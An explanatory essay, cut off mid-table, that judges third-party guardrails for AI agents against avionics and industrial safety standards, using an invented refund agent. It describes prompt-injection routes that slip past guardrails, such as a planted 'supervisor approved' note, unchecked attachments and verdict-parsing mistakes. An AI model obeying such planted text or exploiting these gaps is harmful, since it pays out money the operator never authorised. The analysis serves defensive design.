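# Third-party guardrails in AI agents, judged by avionics and industrial safety rules

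## Third-party guardrails and the basic terms of safety engineering

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its next steps and carries them out by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. A guardrail is any component that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block or flag them. Developers often get their guardrails from another company, called the supplier. The developer who builds the guardrail into an agent, and who is responsible for what the agent does, is called the integrator.

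Aircraft makers, chemical plants and nuclear operators have been integrators in this sense for decades. They buy operating systems, controllers and valves that nobody designed for their particular aircraft or plant, and they have to show that the whole system is still safe. Their rules depend on a small set of terms. Guardrail suppliers mostly don't use those terms, which causes much of the difficulty in applying the rules to guardrails.

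### One e-mail through a refund agent

In this invented example, a company runs an agent that reads customer e-mail and can issue refunds. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day. Ten of them result from prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts text into an e-mail or attachment in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction and pay out. The company relies on two checks: a guard model that it downloaded and runs itself, and a hosted filter that runs on a supplier's computers. It calls both through a guardrail library.

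An agent handles a refund request in several steps. When a customer's e-mail arrives, the agent's software passes the text to the language model together with the company's standing instructions. The model works out that it needs the order record and the refund policy. It calls a database tool, which returns the record as more text for the model to read. It then calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The tool pays the refund and returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the customer. This is a short run, since agents often go through dozens of steps for a single request, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026).

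A guardrail can sit at almost any point along the way. The names in the right-hand column come from NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which calls each check a "rail".

| Step in the refund agent | What a check can examine there | NVIDIA's name |
|---|---|---|
| The e-mail arrives | The customer's text, before the model sees it | Input rail |
| The agent fetches the refund policy | The retrieved passages | Retrieval rail |
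| The exchange with the customer runs over several messages | Whether the conversation keeps to an allowed course | Dialog rail |
| The agent calls the database or refund tool | The arguments of the call and the result | Execution rail |
| The reply goes out | The model's text | Output rail |

Guardrails can target more than text and tool calls. *Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) draws on 32 papers to list targets that also include an agent's goals, plans, memory and interactions with other agents. It matches each target with possible responses. For example, a guardrail can block a prompt or a tool call, but for intermediate results the paper lists only flagging, evaluation and human intervention.

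A guardrail shown on the diagram may not actually run at that point. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail only for the agent that produces the final answer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. If the company split its agent in two, with the first sorting the mail and the second paying refunds, an input guardrail attached to the second would never run. By default, input guardrails also run at the same time as the model and its tool calls, so a quick refund could go out before the check finishes. The integrator can instead choose a blocking mode, in which the agent waits for the check.

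OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which for the refund agent means just before the payment. A detector of planted instructions is of little use there, because the refund call contains an order number and an amount but no suspicious text. The payment step needs a check that compares the amount with the order, and neither of the company's two purchased components does that.

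### Guard models, guardrail libraries and hosted guardrails

A guard model is a trained model that returns a verdict on a piece of text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that labels a prompt "benign" or "malicious". *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, even if it is harmless or unlikely to succeed.

This leaves out more than a buyer might expect. For example, the planted text could look like a note from the company's own staff that a supervisor has already approved a full refund. Because the note doesn't override any instruction, "benign" would arguably be the correct label by Meta's definition, even though the refund would be wrong. The first version of Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because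 it found the objective too broad to be useful.

Other guard models are full language models that act as judges. IBM's Granite Guardian gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a text meets a named criterion, such as jailbreaking or profanity, or one that the integrator writes. One ready-made criterion covers errors of syntax or meaning in tool calls, given the user's request and the available tool. A well-formed refund call could plausibly pass this check even if it carries out a request that an attacker planted. IBM trained and tested the model only on English.

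A guardrail library is installed code that runs checks and connects guard models to an agent. One example is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source Python package. NVIDIA says it intercepts inputs and outputs, applies configurable checks, and blocks or modifies content according to policies the integrator defines. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a thinner library that gives many guard models a common interface. *Introducing any-guardrail* shows that an integrator can swap one guard model for another by changing a name in the code and supplying any settings the new model needs.

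Such convenience hides decisions such as where to set the model's cut-off. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, any-guardrail treats a text as valid if the model's predicted class is "benign". With two classes, that puts the cut-off at a probability of one half. Meta reports the model's detection rate at a different cut-off, the one that gives a false alarm rate of 1%. An integrator who uses Mozilla.ai's library and quotes Meta's figure may therefore be quoting a result for a different setting from the one in use.

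A hosted guardrail runs on the supplier's computers, and the integrator reaches it over a network. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one called Bedrock Guardrails, and in June 2026 it added an interface for agents. The integrator sends text and specifies which checks to run (harmful content, prompt attacks or personal data), and the service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the service does not block, pass or redact anything. The integrator writes the part of the guardrail that sets the threshold and responds to the scores.

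### What the integrator cannot inspect

An integrator wants to know how a guardrail behaves, when it changes and what it misses. Public weights or source code provide some of this information, but less than the word "open" implies.

| | Guard model with public weights | Library with public source code | Hosted guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Anyone can test it; the reasons for a verdict stay hidden | Readable in the code, except where the code calls a model | Open to testing only through the service |
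| Updates | The integrator decides when; the effects of retraining stay hidden | Every change is visible, and the integrator can fix the version | The supplier decides when and what |
| Coverage | Training data and private test sets stay hidden | No better known than that of the models it calls | Hidden, apart from the supplier's description |

Behaviour here means the guard model's verdict on inputs that nobody has tried yet. With the weights on its own machine, the refund company can run any text through the model as often as it likes and keep the results. It still cannot predict from the weights which wording of a planted instruction will get through, because a trained network is a very large number of fitted values, without the branches an engineer can follow in a conventional program to see what happens on each.

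A guardrail model that the integrator has downloaded stays the same until someone replaces it, but a hosted filter can change overnight. AWS advertises its new interface as having "no guardrail IDs to track and no versions to manage", which helps developers who manage dozens of configurations. Those versions are of the customer's own settings. AWS's announcement mentions no version number for the detectors that produce the scores, so a company that tested a threshold of 0.7 in June would have no label showing whether the same detector was in use in September. Shamsujjoha and colleagues count adaptability as a desirable quality in a guardrail, and give the example of a chatbot that updates its own guardrails to catch new offensive terms. For a safety engineer, such updates mean that earlier test results can stop being valid without notice.

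Coverage, meaning the kinds of attack, the languages, and the lengths and formats of text for which the guardrail works, is the hardest of these to assess from outside. Publishing the weights barely helps. Meta describes Prompt Guard 2's training data only in outline (public datasets, its own synthetic injections, and material from attacks on earlier versions) and measured jailbreak detection on a private benchmark. It does state several limits that matter for the refund agent. The model takes 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so the company running the agent has to split a long e-mail thread into segments and check each one. Meta evaluated the model in eight languages, and Polish, which a customer might write in, is not among them. Meta's current developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, recommends fine-tuning on the application's own data for the best results. This is sensible advice,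 but an integrator who follows it ends up running a model that Meta never tested.

The way an integrator connects a component can also reduce its coverage. In one AWS example for the prompt attack filter, the developer tags the user's text so that the filter will not mistake the developer's own instructions for an attack. The filter then checks only the tagged text. If the refund company tagged the body of the e-mail but forgot the attachment, the filter would not check the attachment for planted instructions. Even a correctly connected guardrail may not suit the company using it. Mozilla.ai reports that one of the biggest complaints about guard models is poor performance in a company's specific setting, either because the model's categories of harm do not match the company's or because the company's text differs from the model's training data.

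### Safety functions, demands and grades

Safety engineers begin with a hazard and work towards components. In the refund agent, the hazard is a payment that nobody is owed. A safety function is a specified action that puts or keeps the system in a safe state when a particular hazard arises. On an industrial boiler, it might be to shut off the fuel when the pressure passes a limit. For the refund agent, the safe state is a refund on hold, so the safety function could be to hold a refund for staff review when the customer's order does not justify it.

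A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. The refund agent faces ten demands a day, or 3,650 a year. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safety function fails when a demand occurs. If it failed on one demand in 100, the company would pay out on 36 or 37 planted instructions a year.

The standards specify how small that probability must be. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems that contain electrical, electronic or programmable parts. According to the 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009), it covers the management, specification, design, operation, maintenance and modification of these systems. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published work on applying the standard to industrial boilers whose controls can shut them down automatically. The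 standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to the strictest, SIL 4, and each sets how reliable a safety function must be.

In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome describe DUST-EXPERT, an early example of a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts. Its developers had to justify their safety claims to SIL 2, which in this case meant that the probability of a dangerous result was between one in 1,000 and one in 100 per consultation. A guardrail is fairly similar, since each suspicious e-mail, like each consultation, is a separate occasion on which the software can give a harmful answer.

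In aviation, DO-178C governs how developers plan, write, verify and control the software in aircraft systems and equipment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as one way to show compliance with the airworthiness rules, though an applicant may propose another. Each piece of software has a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the developer must satisfy and what evidence is required but, unlike a SIL, does not carry a failure rate.

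Nuclear rules govern the quality of components that perform a plant's safety functions. In the United States, a procedure called commercial-grade dedication lets an operator use an ordinary commercial part in such a role once someone has identified and verified the characteristics on which safety depends.

### COTS and SOUP

Engineers use two terms for software from outside their organisation, each with a different emphasis. One is COTS (commercial off-the-shelf), which describes how the buyer obtained the software. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, defined COTS software as "commercially available applications sold by vendors through public catalog listings". Under that definition, COTS software is not meant to be customised, and software that a vendor writes under contract for one application does not qualify.

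A guard model fits this definition badly. Meta, for example, gives Prompt Guard 2 away and encourages users to fine-tune it. The definition caused problems long before guard models existed. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study* (Krodel, 2001), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, replaced it with a broader one: any software that a company did not develop in-house for a specific application, and whose development the user knows little or nothing about. The refund company's guard model, library and hosted filter all meet the first half of that definition because they come from outside the company. They meet the second half to varying degrees, since a public code repository may preserve much of the library's history.

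The term SOUP describes software by what is not known about it. It goes back at least to 2001, when the safety consultancy Adelard wrote two reports for HSE on how to use pre-existing software in a way that complies with IEC 61508. Bishop and colleagues spelled it out as "software of uncertain pedigree". The medical device industry adopted the acronym, but in its software standard, IEC 62304, it stands for "software of unknown provenance". The definition that the Johner Institute reproduces covers generally available software that was not developed for the device, as well as older software without adequate development records. The US Food and Drug Administration used "Software of Unknown Pedigree" in guidance of 2005 and dropped the term in 2023, according to the Johner Institute. Under any of these definitions, SOUP may be excellent, but the buyer lacks the means to show it. Bishop and colleagues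 give reasons to expect that a widely used product will become more reliable.

Their examples of SOUP include graphics libraries, compilers, operating system kernels and complete industrial controllers. A guardrail library would fit that list, but a hosted filter would not, because its buyer, unlike the buyer of a compiler, has no copy of the software.

The second difference is how visible failures are. DUST-EXPERT ran on Microsoft Windows, which was SOUP. Its safety case dealt with Windows briefly, on the grounds that the user would notice a crash or a freeze if the operating system failed to display something or to open a file. A guard model that misses a planted instruction returns "benign", as it does for the thousands of harmless e-mails that day. Nobody notices the failure, at least until the damage shows up in the accounts.

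### Grading a component by what depends on it

A component's SIL or software level depends on the function it serves in a particular system. Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), EASA's guidance on airborne software, the system safety process assigns the minimum software level based on the severity of the failure conditions for a given function. The same operating system could need level A in a flight control computer and level E in a seat-back screen. Krodel puts a safety assessment of the whole system first for the same reason. Engineers need to know which failures are critical before they can say what a purchased component has to be good enough for.

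Sites in Britain that hold large quantities of dangerous substances submit safety reports to regulators. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, each report should list all of the site's safety-related control functions or systems, identify each one individually, and name the standard used in the design.

Few developers of agents could produce such a list for their guardrails. They often add a guardrail because a tutorial shows how, and pick its categories from the supplier's menu. OpenAI's worked example is a guardrail that stops a customer-support agent from doing mathematics homework. The code that halts the run would look much the same if the guardrail protected a bank account from an attacker, and nothing in it records which purpose the guardrail serves. The research literature has a similar gap. Shamsujjoha and colleagues set out fourteen quality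 attributes for guardrails, from accuracy to interpretability, but don't include a limit on how often a guardrail may fail when it has to act.

In safety engineering, credit is the part of a safety requirement that a component is accepted as meeting. An integrator may claim no credit for a guardrail if the rest of the system meets the requirement without it. Such a guardrail arguably needs no grade because nobody relies on it alone, and Meta calls Prompt Guard an "additional layer of defense". But integrators tend to start giving guardrails credit without saying so. Suppose the refund company used to have staff approve every refund above 50 euros, then raised the limit to 500 after installing the filter because the filter seemed to work. The company has now given the filter credit for every refund between 50 and 500 euros, without documenting it or asking what failure rate would justify the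 change.

Writing the safety function down makes the choice explicit and shows how much of the function lies outside the purchased parts. "Hold any refund that the order does not justify" includes the guard model and the hosted filter, but also the library that calls them, the threshold, the code that puts a payment on hold, and what happens when the hosted filter does not respond. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends denying the action if a review times out. A refund agent that pays when the filter is down has a different safety function from one that waits, even if both companies bought the same filter.

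## What a supplier must tell the integrator

The refund company can write down its safety function by itself, but to show that the function works, it needs facts about the guard model and the hosted filter that only their suppliers have. Aircraft makers have had the same problem with operating systems, and plant builders with controllers. Both industries now have written lists of what a supplier must hand over, detailed enough to check a guardrail's documentation against.

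### Credit for one objective at a time

Before December 2004, a company that sold one operating system to several avionics makers had to show the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the software complied with DO-178B in each new system. It could either resubmit its records and repeat the work, or trace the records to an earlier approval and justify why they still applied. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular also known as AC 20-148, introduced the first procedure for carrying accepted evidence directly from one customer's project to another's. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) quotes an FAA engineer who called it a "first in avionics", but adds that people were still weighing the cost against uncertain benefits.

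The circular is voluntary, and the FAA still lists it as active. It refers throughout to DO-178B, although the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the newer DO-178C. Under the circular, a reusable component is the software plus the records of how the supplier planned, wrote and tested it. A file of model weights without such records would not qualify.

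DO-178B sets objectives for each software level. For each objective, the supplier states how much credit it seeks, what it assumes about the integrator's use of the component, which documents show compliance, and what work remains. Full credit means that the supplier's evidence satisfies the objective completely. With partial credit, the integrator has to do the rest of the work, and with no credit, it has to do all of it. The FAA does not let a supplier claim full credit if the integrator has to do anything more, even if the supplier has specified exactly what to do.

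For an operating system, three of the entries might look like this (the example is invented).

| Objective | Credit | Assumption | Supplier's evidence | Left to the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source code follows the coding standard | Full | Nobody changes the source code | Review records | Nothing, once it has confirmed the assumption |
| The program copes with abnormal inputs | Partial | The integrator uses the same compiler and settings | Test cases and results from the supplier's computer | Repeating the tests on the aircraft's computer |
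| The software requirements agree with those of the aircraft system | None | None | None | The whole objective |

The supplier gets no credit for showing that its software agrees with the aircraft system, because it does not know which aircraft will use the software. The FAA warns integrators that a reusable component is unlikely to satisfy every objective, and expects them to run most of the timing, memory and integration tests themselves.

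The credit holds only if the supplier's assumptions hold. If the supplier assumed a particular compiler and the integrator uses another, the integrator loses the credit for that objective. This rule would have exposed the mismatch between the cut-off behind Meta's figure for Prompt Guard 2 and the one in Mozilla.ai's library, because the supplier would have had to list the cut-off as an assumption next to the detection rate.

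### The data package

The supplier has to support its credit claims with data. This includes the software's requirements, design description, source code and executable code, an index that identifies the exact configuration, and a summary of what the supplier did to comply. It also includes a description of the interfaces, instructions and limits for installation, and the supplier's test cases, procedures and results. The integrator needs the test cases most when it has to repeat the tests on its own equipment.

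Two of the FAA's requirements would be particularly useful for guardrails. The supplier must analyse every setting that a user can change and describe its effect on function and performance, and it must list the tests that the setting affects. In Bedrock Guardrails, for example, the developer chooses a filter strength for each category of content, according to AWS. This strength sets the confidence cut-off for a match, according to documentation from the software company Redpanda. The required analysis would show the refund company how many more attacks the filter would miss, and how many fewer harmless e-mails it would stop, if the company lowered the strength by one step.

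The supplier must also analyse any behaviour of the component that could harm the user's system, such as vulnerabilities, delays in data or the effects of hardware failures. The supplier doesn't need to know the user's system for this. For example, a guardrail supplier could state how its model treats text beyond its length limit and leave the refund company to work out the consequences.

Open problem reports describe known faults that the supplier has not fixed. The supplier provides them with an analysis of their possible effects, and the integrator then repeats the analysis for its own system, since a fault that matters in one system may be harmless in another. For example, a filter's failure to read text inside spreadsheets is a problem for a company that accepts invoices as attachments, but not for one that accepts only plain text.

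Guard models are hard to fit into this part of the scheme. A problem report for an operating system describes a departure from a written requirement. A guard model is a classifier, so it is bound to get some texts wrong, and a list of every text it has missed would have no end. The supplier could still report weaknesses by type, such as a language, a file format or a way of disguising instructions. Under the FAA's scheme, reports go to the integrator, and to the FAA if it asks, but they don't have to be published. A supplier worried that the list would tell attackers what to try could therefore keep it from the public.

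The last item in the package is a data sheet, which summarises the component's functions, limits, assumptions, configuration and open problems, along with any safety concerns at its interfaces. It also gives measured characteristics such as code size, spare processing time and spare memory. It is the item most like a model card, the description that developers usually publish with a model. Unlike with a model card, the integrator or the FAA can look up the records behind each line.

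After delivery, the supplier must keep a list of everyone who buys or uses the component and agree with them on how to share reports of problems in service. Anyone who downloads a guard model from a public site and passes it on to a colleague would be missing from such a list.

### Escrow

Many suppliers don't want to give customers their source code. The circular lets a supplier hold some of the package in escrow, such as the code or the design description, so that the customer can consult it without receiving a copy. All the parties must agree on which items to hold in escrow and record the agreement in the plans for the component and the system. The FAA must be able to see everything, whatever the companies' contract says. The customer may also need access if someone has to modify the system. The supplier has to preserve the data so that aircraft stay safe even if the supplier goes out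 of business.

The training data and private test sets are the obvious things to put in escrow for a guard model. An integrator has good reasons to want someone to check them, even if the supplier is right to keep them from competitors and attackers. But escrow works in aviation because the FAA has the right to inspect the material and can refuse certification, and nobody has that role for a refund agent. An independent laboratory could check the data and tests, but the supplier would have to agree and somebody would have to pay.

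### The acceptance letter

The FAA first accepts a component within a real project, and it writes the acceptance letter only after it has certified or authorised a product that uses the component. The letter lists the approved documents (with their numbers and revisions), the computer environment, the software level, the supplier's assumptions, and the known limits and problems. It also summarises the issues that came up in the first project and the extra work that the first integrator did.

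The letter goes to the supplier, who can show it to later customers. If the component has not changed and the new use stays within the letter's limits, the next project can normally use the component without another FAA review of its data. The scheme saves money by avoiding that repeat review, but the FAA expects the first customer to spend more on making the component reusable than it would have spent on software for a single system.

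The letter also has to emphasise that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project". The FAA accepted the supplier's evidence on the basis of assumptions, and only the next integrator can show that they hold in its aircraft. The integrator has to check whether the open problems are harmless there, whether timing and memory are sufficient, and whether any safety problems have appeared in service since the letter. If these checks raise concerns, the FAA may reassess the component's data. The letter is no longer valid if the component changes.

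Guardrail suppliers offer customer stories, which look similar. AWS's product page for Bedrock Guardrails features the money-transfer company Remitly and the lift maker KONE, both users of Amazon's Bedrock service. The headlines of these stories give no revision numbers, assumptions or open problems. Even if Remitly had tested the filter thoroughly on its own customers' messages, the refund company could not tell from this whether the filter catches instructions hidden in a Polish invoice.

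### The safety manual

Process plants and machinery makers use safety manuals to pass information about a component from its manufacturer to the integrator. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains why this is necessary. The manufacturer knows the component's design and how it fails, but not the system around it, the site conditions or how the owner will maintain it. The integrator knows all of those but little about the component's design.

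For software, the requirement for a safety manual is in Annex D of IEC 61508-3. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) marks this annex as "normative", which means that anyone claiming to comply with the standard must follow it. According to the 61508 Association, a component sold as compliant but without a safety manual does not comply, even if it has a certificate. The manual can have another title or be split across several documents, as long as everyone who may want to use the component in a safety function can get the information.

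The 61508 Association (2024) turns Annex D into sixteen points for assessors to check. Several concern configuration: which version of the software the manual covers, what hardware and other software it needs, how to install it, and how to set it up for the safety function. The association's more detailed *CASS Guide 508 SW IEC 61508-3 Software TOEs* (2023) adds the operating system version and a list of requirements the supplier has not implemented. A guardrail supplier could list, for example, a requirement to read text in images that its filter doesn't yet meet.

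In the manual, the supplier must state the assumptions that justify safe use of the component. Suppliers need assumptions because they cannot design for every possible safety function. The supplier must also state what competence the integrator needs. For a guard model, this might include knowing how to build a test set and use it to choose a cut-off, which many web developers have never done.

The supplier must also tell the integrator how the component handles faults and what its safe state is. The safe state is the condition a software component falls back to when something goes wrong, and the integrator has to design the rest of the system around it. The refund agent has its own safe state, which is to put the refund on hold. Whether it reaches that state depends partly on what the guardrail returns when it runs out of memory or receives a file it cannot read. The integrator's code can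 hold the refund if the guardrail returns an error, but the refund goes through if the guardrail returns "benign".

The manual has to list outstanding issues, much like the FAA's open problem reports, include instructions for reporting faults, and separate binding rules from recommendations. The binding rules include the residual risks that the supplier passes on to the integrator, so an integrator who accepts the manual knows which risks it is taking on. A supplier who has not considered security must say so.

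Finally, the supplier must justify every claim in the manual. The evidence can come from the supplier's records, or the integrator can create it or add to it. The integrator cannot use the component in a safety-related system if nobody has evidence to support an assessment of it. The association notes that suppliers don't have to publish confidential security information as long as integrators have what they need to support their work.

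Guard models don't quite fit the standard's division between hardware and software. Hardware manuals give failure modes and estimated failure rates, because parts break at random, while software manuals deal mainly with specifications, interfaces, installation and compatibility. A guard model is software, but it also fails on a measurable share of demands, and that share depends on the texts it receives. Its manual would therefore need the software items plus a failure rate and a description of the texts the supplier used to measure that rate.

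### Two guardrails checked against twelve items

Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter guard model that classifies text and images as "safe" or "unsafe". Meta released it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), and designed it to work with its Llama 4 language models, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It looks for harmful content. Meta directs developers to a separate product, Prompt Guard 2, to detect attacks on prompts. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* contains the model card and licence, on a page that shows about 76,000 downloads in a month.

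Developers can attach Bedrock Guardrails, the hosted service, to a model or an agent, or call it through the newer interface that returns only scores. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the attached form, which replaces blocked text with a message the developer has written. Other AWS pages contain more of what a safety manual would include. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that the service does not check "reasoning content blocks", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A post on AWS's security blog about adding checks at several points in an agent calls for the agent to have the minimum necessary access to tools, narrowly written instructions and validated business logic.

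The table compares these documents with twelve items condensed from the association's sixteen points. "Absent" means that the document named in the cell does not include the item. "Not checked" marks an item that would normally be in a supplier's service terms, because the comparison does not cover those terms for AWS. It also leaves out Meta's separate Developer Use Guide, which might include some of the missing items.

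| Safety-manual item | Llama Guard 4 | Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | **Given.** Meta names the model and offers its weights for download | **Absent.** AWS updates the underlying models automatically and gives no version for them |
| Function | **Given.** Meta defines 14 categories of harm | **Given.** AWS lists five kinds of filter |
| Hardware and software environment | **Partly.** Meta mentions a single graphics processor and a preview release of a software library, with no figures for memory or speed | **Partly.** AWS names the types of model supported and warns that features vary by region |
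| Assumptions | **Partly.** Meta names the language models it had in mind | **Partly.** AWS describes the agent it expects, in a blog post |
| Competence of the integrator | **Absent** from Meta's model card | **Absent** from AWS's description |
| Instructions for use | **Given.** Meta provides example code | **Given.** AWS describes each step, and AWS shows how to tag text |
| Known problems | **Partly.** Meta describes general weaknesses but lists no individual faults | **Partly.** AWS excludes reasoning content |
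| Fault handling and safe state | **Absent.** Meta does not cover unreadable verdicts | **Partly.** AWS explains what follows a block, but not what follows an outage |
| Support and fault reports | **Partly.** Meta invites reports of vulnerabilities without committing to fixes | **Not checked** |
| Binding rules of use | **Partly.** Meta's licence imposes a use policy but no technical rules | **Partly.** AWS says developers "should" tag user text |
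| Security | **Partly.** Meta warns that attacks may bypass the model | **Partly.** AWS says its updates address new attacks |
| Justification of claims | **Partly.** Meta reports results on an in-house test set | **Partly.** AWS advertises blocking "up to 88%" of harmful content, which sets no minimum |

Llama Guard 4 has three items marked "given", seven "partly" and two "absent". Bedrock Guardrails has two, seven and two, with one item unchecked. Another reader could move a few of these marks by a step, since "partly" covers everything from a useful warning to a single sentence. Both suppliers explain well what the product is for and how to start using it, but they are much weaker on what happens when it fails.

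Llama Guard 4's model card doesn't say how to handle faults, and that omission could easily cause an accident. Llama Guard 4 is a language model that writes its verdict as text, either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a category code. If the refund company's programmer blocks an e-mail only when "unsafe" appears in the output, a garbled output lets the e-mail through. Checking for "safe" instead could be worse, because "unsafe" contains "safe" and even e-mails the model flagged could go through. A safety manual would include a binding rule to accept only an exact "safe" and hold everything else, which would avoid both mistakes.

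For Bedrock Guardrails, the missing version label is the most serious gap. AWS says it updates the models behind the filters from time to time and recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails. Its guidance for agents also recommends running a standard set of harmless and malicious inputs at every configuration change or release. The refund company can do this for its own releases, but it has no version label that shows when an AWS update makes another test necessary.

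Compatibility information sometimes comes from neither the supplier nor the integrator. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* says that the any-guardrail library deliberately does not support Llama Guard 4 because of the software the model uses to process images. A refund company planning to switch from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4 through the library would need to know this before choosing the model. A complete safety manual would at least specify the required software precisely enough to alert the company to the problem.

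### The refund agent in credit form

The FAA's credit form shows how useful these documents are for one purpose. Here, that purpose is the refund agent's safety function, which is to hold unjustified refunds.

| | Llama Guard 4 | Bedrock's prompt attack filter |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | None | Partial at most |
| Stated coverage | Content that encourages harm, including fraud and scams; abuse of code interpreters | User text that tries to override the developer's instructions |
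| Assumptions | The agent runs on a Llama 4 model | The developer tags all text from outside; the agent has limited tool access and validated business logic |
| Supplier's evidence | Average results over 13 categories | A headline figure for harmful content in general |
| Left to the integrator | The whole safety function | Tests on its own e-mail, proof that attachments are tagged, and a check of each refund against the order |

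Llama Guard 4's "non-violent crimes" category includes financial crimes such as fraud and money laundering, but Meta defines it as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes. An e-mail that says a supervisor has approved a refund does not encourage anyone to commit fraud, and neither does the agent's polite confirmation that the money is on its way. The only category Meta added for tool calls, code interpreter abuse, covers things like denial-of-service attacks and breaking out of a restricted environment, not overpayments. Meta's published averages also leave this category out. The model may still be useful for keeping abusive language out of the agent's replies, but that is a different objective and would need its own row.

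The prompt attack filter comes closer, because it looks for the kind of text that causes many of the ten daily demands, but it can earn only partial credit. According to Redpanda, the filter examines only input. AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a guardrail attached to an agent applies to the prompts sent to the agent and the responses it returns. The refund call happens between the prompt and the response. The developer can write extra code to check tool calls too, as AWS's security blog post describes, but a refund call contains little that a filter for planted text could detect.

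The assumptions are a bigger problem. AWS expects the agent to have validated business logic before the developer adds the checks. In the refund agent, that logic would have to compare each refund with the order, and the company has not built that check. Under the FAA's rule, an integrator who does not meet the assumptions gets no credit. So if AWS's expectation counted as a formal assumption, the company would have to build the order check before it could claim any credit for the filter. With that check, it would also depend much less on the filter.

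### What suppliers could add cheaply

A supplier might fairly reply that nobody intended a model card to be a safety manual. AWS (2024) describes its equivalent, the AI Service Card, as a way to make its services more transparent by putting intended uses, limitations and design choices in one place. Meta provides Llama Guard 4 "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate. Neither company claims to comply with IEC 61508, so neither has broken the standard's rules by leaving out information it requires.

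But if the refund company relies on the filter to stop payments, it needs the missing facts whatever the supplier meant the document to be. IEC 61508 is flexible about who provides the evidence and what the document is called, though somebody has to provide it. For several items, the supplier could do so in an afternoon, while each customer would need days of experiments to get the same information.

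The best example of what a supplier should tell the integrator is how the guardrail behaves when it fails. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for the guard model Qwen3Guard, *Qwen3 Guard*, states in one line that the library "fails closed", treating the text as invalid, when it cannot read a verdict in the model's output. The refund company can design its system to handle that behaviour. AWS could similarly state what its service returns during an outage, and Meta could add a rule for unreadable verdicts to its example code.

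With little effort, a supplier could also list its assumptions in one place, clearly separate what developers must do from what they should do, give the settings behind each published test result, and state the skills an integrator needs. Adding a version label to a hosted detector would probably also take little effort, since the supplier presumably tracks its own releases. Keeping old versions running so that customers can choose when to move would take much more work, but a customer could benefit from the label even if the supplier didn't do this.

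Suppliers could agree on a common format so that customers can compare products. Industrial suppliers already do this. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, part of a standard for safety communication between machines, lists what every supplier's manual must contain. Each manual must include instructions for configuring and testing the device, the probability of failure for each connection, and information on how to calculate the response time.

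Justification takes the most work. Meta's results are averages over its own test set, which other companies cannot inspect. Even with a perfect description of that set, the refund company would not know how the model performs on its own customers' e-mail. A supplier could share more of its tests, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, but it cannot test every customer's mix of languages, attachments and attackers, and Annex D doesn't require it to. The integrator has to produce that part of the evidence, often for a component whose development records it will never see.

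## Accepting a component without its development records

Meta will not redevelop Prompt Guard 2 under a safety standard at the request of one refund company, and the model's training records are not public. Engineers in process plants, aviation and nuclear power have dealt with many components like this, including some very good ones. Their procedures differ, but they all replace the missing records, at least in part, with an examination of the finished component. This can work for a guardrail library, but it works much less well for a guard model.

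### Three routes for pre-existing software

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, gives three ways to justify using existing software. Route 1S, compliant development, is for software the supplier developed to the standard. Route 2S, proven in use, relies on records of past operation. Route 3S is an assessment, after the fact, of software that was not developed to the standard. The S stands for "systematic", because the routes address failures caused by design mistakes rather than worn parts.

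The 61508 Association says the integrator must justify its choice of route with both figures and reasoning, and needs a safety manual whichever route it chooses. The association describes Route 3S as the option for software without enough operating hours for a proven-in-use argument.

Route 3S is the only route left for the refund company. The company cannot use Route 1S because neither Meta nor AWS claims to have followed the standard. Route 2S would require records of how often the guard model has failed, and most of its failures go unnoticed.

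### Route 3S applied to the guard model

The association breaks Route 3S down into eight points for assessors. The last column of the table applies them to Prompt Guard 2.

| Point | What the integrator has to show | Prompt Guard 2 in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A full specification for the new use, as precise as for any safety software of the same grade | Possible |
| Safety properties | Evidence of the properties that justify using the software | Partly possible, through tests |
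| Design | A description precise enough to show that the software meets the requirements | Not possible for the trained part |
| Integration | How the software and hardware fit together | Possible |
| Verification | Documented tests and reviews, including reviews of all parts of the code | Tests possible; review of the trained part not possible |
| Unneeded functions | That they cannot keep the system from meeting its safety requirements | Possible |
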